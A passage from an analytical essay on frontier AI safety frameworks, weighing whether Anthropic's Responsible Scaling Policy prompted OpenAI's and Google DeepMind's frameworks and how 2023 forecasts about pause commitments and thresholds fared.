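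Company growth could also explain the changes. A company with many departments needs written rules for questions that twenty people sharing an office could mostly settle by talking. Anthropic says the RSP made the importance of safeguards clear to a large and growing organisation. Growth also brings in money for security work and makes the company a more attractive target for thieves.

These explanations account better for companies doing more about safety than for the form their policies took. Growth might lead a company to write a confidential manual, and political pressure might lead it to publish general principles, but neither would necessarily lead it to publish a list of abilities and say what it would do if a model acquired them. That form came from METR's work in 2023, and Anthropic was the first large developer to publish a policy that used it.

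### The same people behind both

Earlier practices and later frameworks may also be correlated because the same people produced both. Amodei helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019. Four years later he wrote several drafts of the RSP from scratch and devised its safety levels, which he said took 10 to 20% of his time over the three months. One of his co-founders spent half their time on it. ARC tested GPT-4 and Claude, and its evaluation team then advised Anthropic on the tests in the RSP. Three of the people who wrote Google DeepMind's framework had already argued for testing models for extreme risks.

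People who worry about catastrophes tend to hold models back, bring in testers and write policies. If such people run a developer, removing its policy might change little about its safety practice. Anthropic kept the first Claude from the public in 2022, before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI fits this pattern less well. It assigned a new team under Aleksander Madry to write its framework, and the public record does not show how many of the team's members had worked on earlier reviews. Some experience probably carried over from the old arrangements, since OpenAI planned to draw on the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4.

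Shared authorship weakens the case for the frameworks without refuting it, because people worried about safety may need a document to get their way. A factory manager who wants fewer accidents may write a safety manual, and the manual can still matter to the workers who read it, most of all after the manager has left. A better test of a framework is therefore what happens when the people who wrote it leave or lose influence, and the three founding companies offer few clear examples. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told Rosie Campbell that it would dissolve her AGI Readiness team, and the following July it still applied its framework's High safeguards to ChatGPT agent. But there is no public evidence that those safeguards ever depended on her team.

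### Did Anthropic's policy prompt the others?

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. In its assessment of February 2026, Anthropic counted this as a success and wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". It also admitted that other hopes had failed, including the hope that thresholds would create agreement about risks. This admission makes the assessment more credible than promotional material, though the failures also helped Anthropic justify its new policy.

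OpenAI published its framework 90 days after the RSP, which fits the description "a few months". Google DeepMind published its own after 241 days, or almost eight months, which is longer than that phrase suggests.

The order of publication does not show that Anthropic's RSP caused OpenAI's policy. By 26 October 2023, 37 days after the RSP, OpenAI had a team, a list of risks and an outline of its policy. It may have done this work in those five weeks, but it could equally have started before the RSP was published. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint review board already, which used a capability threshold.

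OpenAI certainly knew of the idea. It explained that it was not calling its own document a responsible scaling policy because a model's capabilities can increase dramatically through better algorithms, without much increase in scale. OpenAI would have explained this only if it expected readers to look for the term, so the term had already caught on. But OpenAI could have learned it from METR, which probably also pitched the idea to companies other than Anthropic.

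Governments set the deadlines. When the British government asked companies for their safety policies in autumn 2023, one of its headings was responsible capability scaling, so a company without such a policy had to leave a visible gap in its response. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to write one. Nine of the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025 came after that promise. But eight of the twenty companies that had made the promise by then had not published a framework, so a promise to governments was not enough either.

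In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* that only Anthropic had a policy. But he had heard "positive signals" from other companies and thought they might follow under enough pressure. His remark suggests that other companies were already interested within weeks of the RSP, and that he was not yet sure they would adopt policies of their own.

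The RSP more plausibly influenced what other companies wrote than whether they wrote anything. Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on it. OpenAI was under enough political pressure that it would probably have published some policy by early 2024 even without the RSP. But Anthropic had shown that a leading company would publish thresholds and a promise to pause, which made it harder for the next company to offer only principles.

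### What people expected in 2023

What people wrote when they argued about the RSP in its first weeks is better evidence than what anyone remembers now, because they did not yet know how the policy would turn out. In 2026, a commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly argued that people who say "I told you so" are believable only if they link to where they said it.

Hubinger thought the RSP offered a workable kind of pause. A pause, unlike a permanent stop, needs a condition for ending it, and he proposed writing that condition into company policies. Developers would stop scaling when a model reached a certain ability and resume once they had met a safety target. He expected companies to accept strict conditions on future models because they give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. Governments could then make the policies compulsory, which he thought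 would be easier once most companies had adopted them voluntarily.

Other companies did write policies, and several governments now require them. But Karnofsky concedes that no regulation has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. The voluntary commitment to pause did not last, and Hubinger's own reasoning helps explain why. A promise about future models is easy to make because the burden comes later, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it expected to face that burden within a couple of years.

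In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* wrote that the title was wrong about voluntary policies but could be roughly right about policies that governments enforce. Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step in his plan.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano of ARC wrote that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's RSP would create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures were late. He did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. If Karnofsky's account is right, the forecast about urgency came true for ASL-3. The RSP's thresholds have not led to any publicly known pause.

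Campos had three main complaints. The RSP did not give the probability of harm that Anthropic would accept, so a reader could not tell whether "unlikely" meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. It had no systematic way of finding risks that nobody had thought of. He also objected to what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company that considers itself responsible carry on because others are worse, and he pointed out that every company sees itself that way.

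He was largely right about the clause. He had said that Anthropic adopted only a weak form of it, and a year later Anthropic widened it to cover careless competitors. Probabilities are also still vague, since the first Risk Report used ratings such as "very low." *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a related criticism after comparing the first RSP with British government guidance. It recommended that companies define risk thresholds that others can verify.

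Campos also doubted that companies would strengthen a weak first version, and asked for an example of such improvement within five years in any industry. After three years, Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop, but it has also built the ASL-3 safeguards and added Risk Reports. His doubt was therefore justified about promises, but less so about protections. He also proposed that each company separate what it could do alone from what would be enough to control the risk, and Anthropic did much the same in version 3.0.

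He had asked forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that a model at ASL-3 would cause human extinction. Some of their answers exceeded 1%, and the highest was 5%. Anthropic has run models under ASL-3 for about 19 months without a catastrophe, but that is almost no evidence about whose estimate was right. Even if the true risk were 5% a year, the chance of getting through that period safely would be about 92%.

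Habryka objected to the name "responsible scaling policy" as well as the content. He thought the name implied that a company could scale responsibly and that continuing was the default. In the 2023 dialogue he suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead, under which a company would say when it would stop and when it would resume. He also saw a conflict between using such a document to describe what a company expects to do and using it to bind the company, because a company that can't take back what it writes will avoid writing anything demanding. He thought Anthropic had avoided demanding commitments by leaving the most important decisions, those about ASL-4, for later.

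The two participants estimated how likely Anthropic was to fill that gap. The safety researcher gave about a 60% chance that it would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model triggered ASL-3 first, and Habryka roughly agreed. Anthropic activated ASL-3 after 20 months, so the forecast technically lapsed, but the pessimists were closer to right about whether Anthropic would fill the gap. It had set thresholds for ASL-4 but had not produced the detailed warning tests it had promised, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out, and it had not specified the safeguards.

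Habryka also argued that the RSP contained no real condition for stopping, because Anthropic was confident that it could put the listed security measures in place whenever it needed them. He was right about ASL-3, which Anthropic activated without a publicly known halt in training, but not about the higher levels, where Karnofsky saw no way to comply without a long pause. The requirement at those levels was enough of a constraint that Anthropic removed it before it applied.

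The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more favourable. He called the RSP a strong first step, provided that Anthropic renamed it and did not present it as sufficient. He praised Anthropic's promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But he thought the policy governed the release of models much better than their training, and he worried that politicians would accept it in place of something stricter. Until companies filled in the missing parts, he regarded their statements as talk that did not bind them.

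OpenAI filled in some of them within weeks by publishing actual thresholds. Anthropic's later withdrawal was a step in the opposite direction, and Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many close observers believed the company had broken its commitments. His worry about politicians is harder to check. American federal regulation did stall, but Anthropic attributes this to a new emphasis on competitiveness and growth, which might have stalled regulation even if no company had written a policy.

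### What missing records do to the comparison

All of this depends on what companies chose to publish, and they published less before 2023. Suppose that eight of ten companies had a programme against insider threats in 2022 but only two disclosed it, and that in 2026 the same eight have one and six disclose it. An outsider would conclude that the number of companies with a programme had tripled, when only disclosure had increased.

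This error makes the argument for novelty look stronger, and it affects some conclusions much more than others. It is not a concern for public risk reports, because any issued in 2021 would be known. It matters more for security measures, tests during training and decisions to stop a run, because a company can do all of these without telling anyone. The training pauses of 2026, for example, may have had earlier equivalents that were never made public.

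The Deployment Safety Board shows how easily this can happen. The most detailed company accounts of the board date from October 2023, two years after Microsoft and OpenAI set up its processes. Someone who compared the two periods a month earlier might well have credited Anthropic with inventing reviews triggered by a model's capabilities.

Missing records can also make the earlier period look better than it was. Companies are more likely to describe the boards they set up than the occasions when somebody ignored them, and the fullest account of Microsoft's unapproved test in India appeared more than three years after the event. Anthropic published a schedule for its tests and reported missing it by three days. A developer with no schedule in 2022 could not have missed a deadline, so a simple count of recorded lapses would make that developer look more careful than Anthropic.

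Dated internal documents would be better evidence of whether the frameworks caused the changes than new statements from the companies. Musk's lawsuit has already produced sworn testimony about one disputed review. OpenAI and Microsoft could publish the capability threshold that their joint board used for GPT-4 at little risk, since that model is now far behind the frontier.
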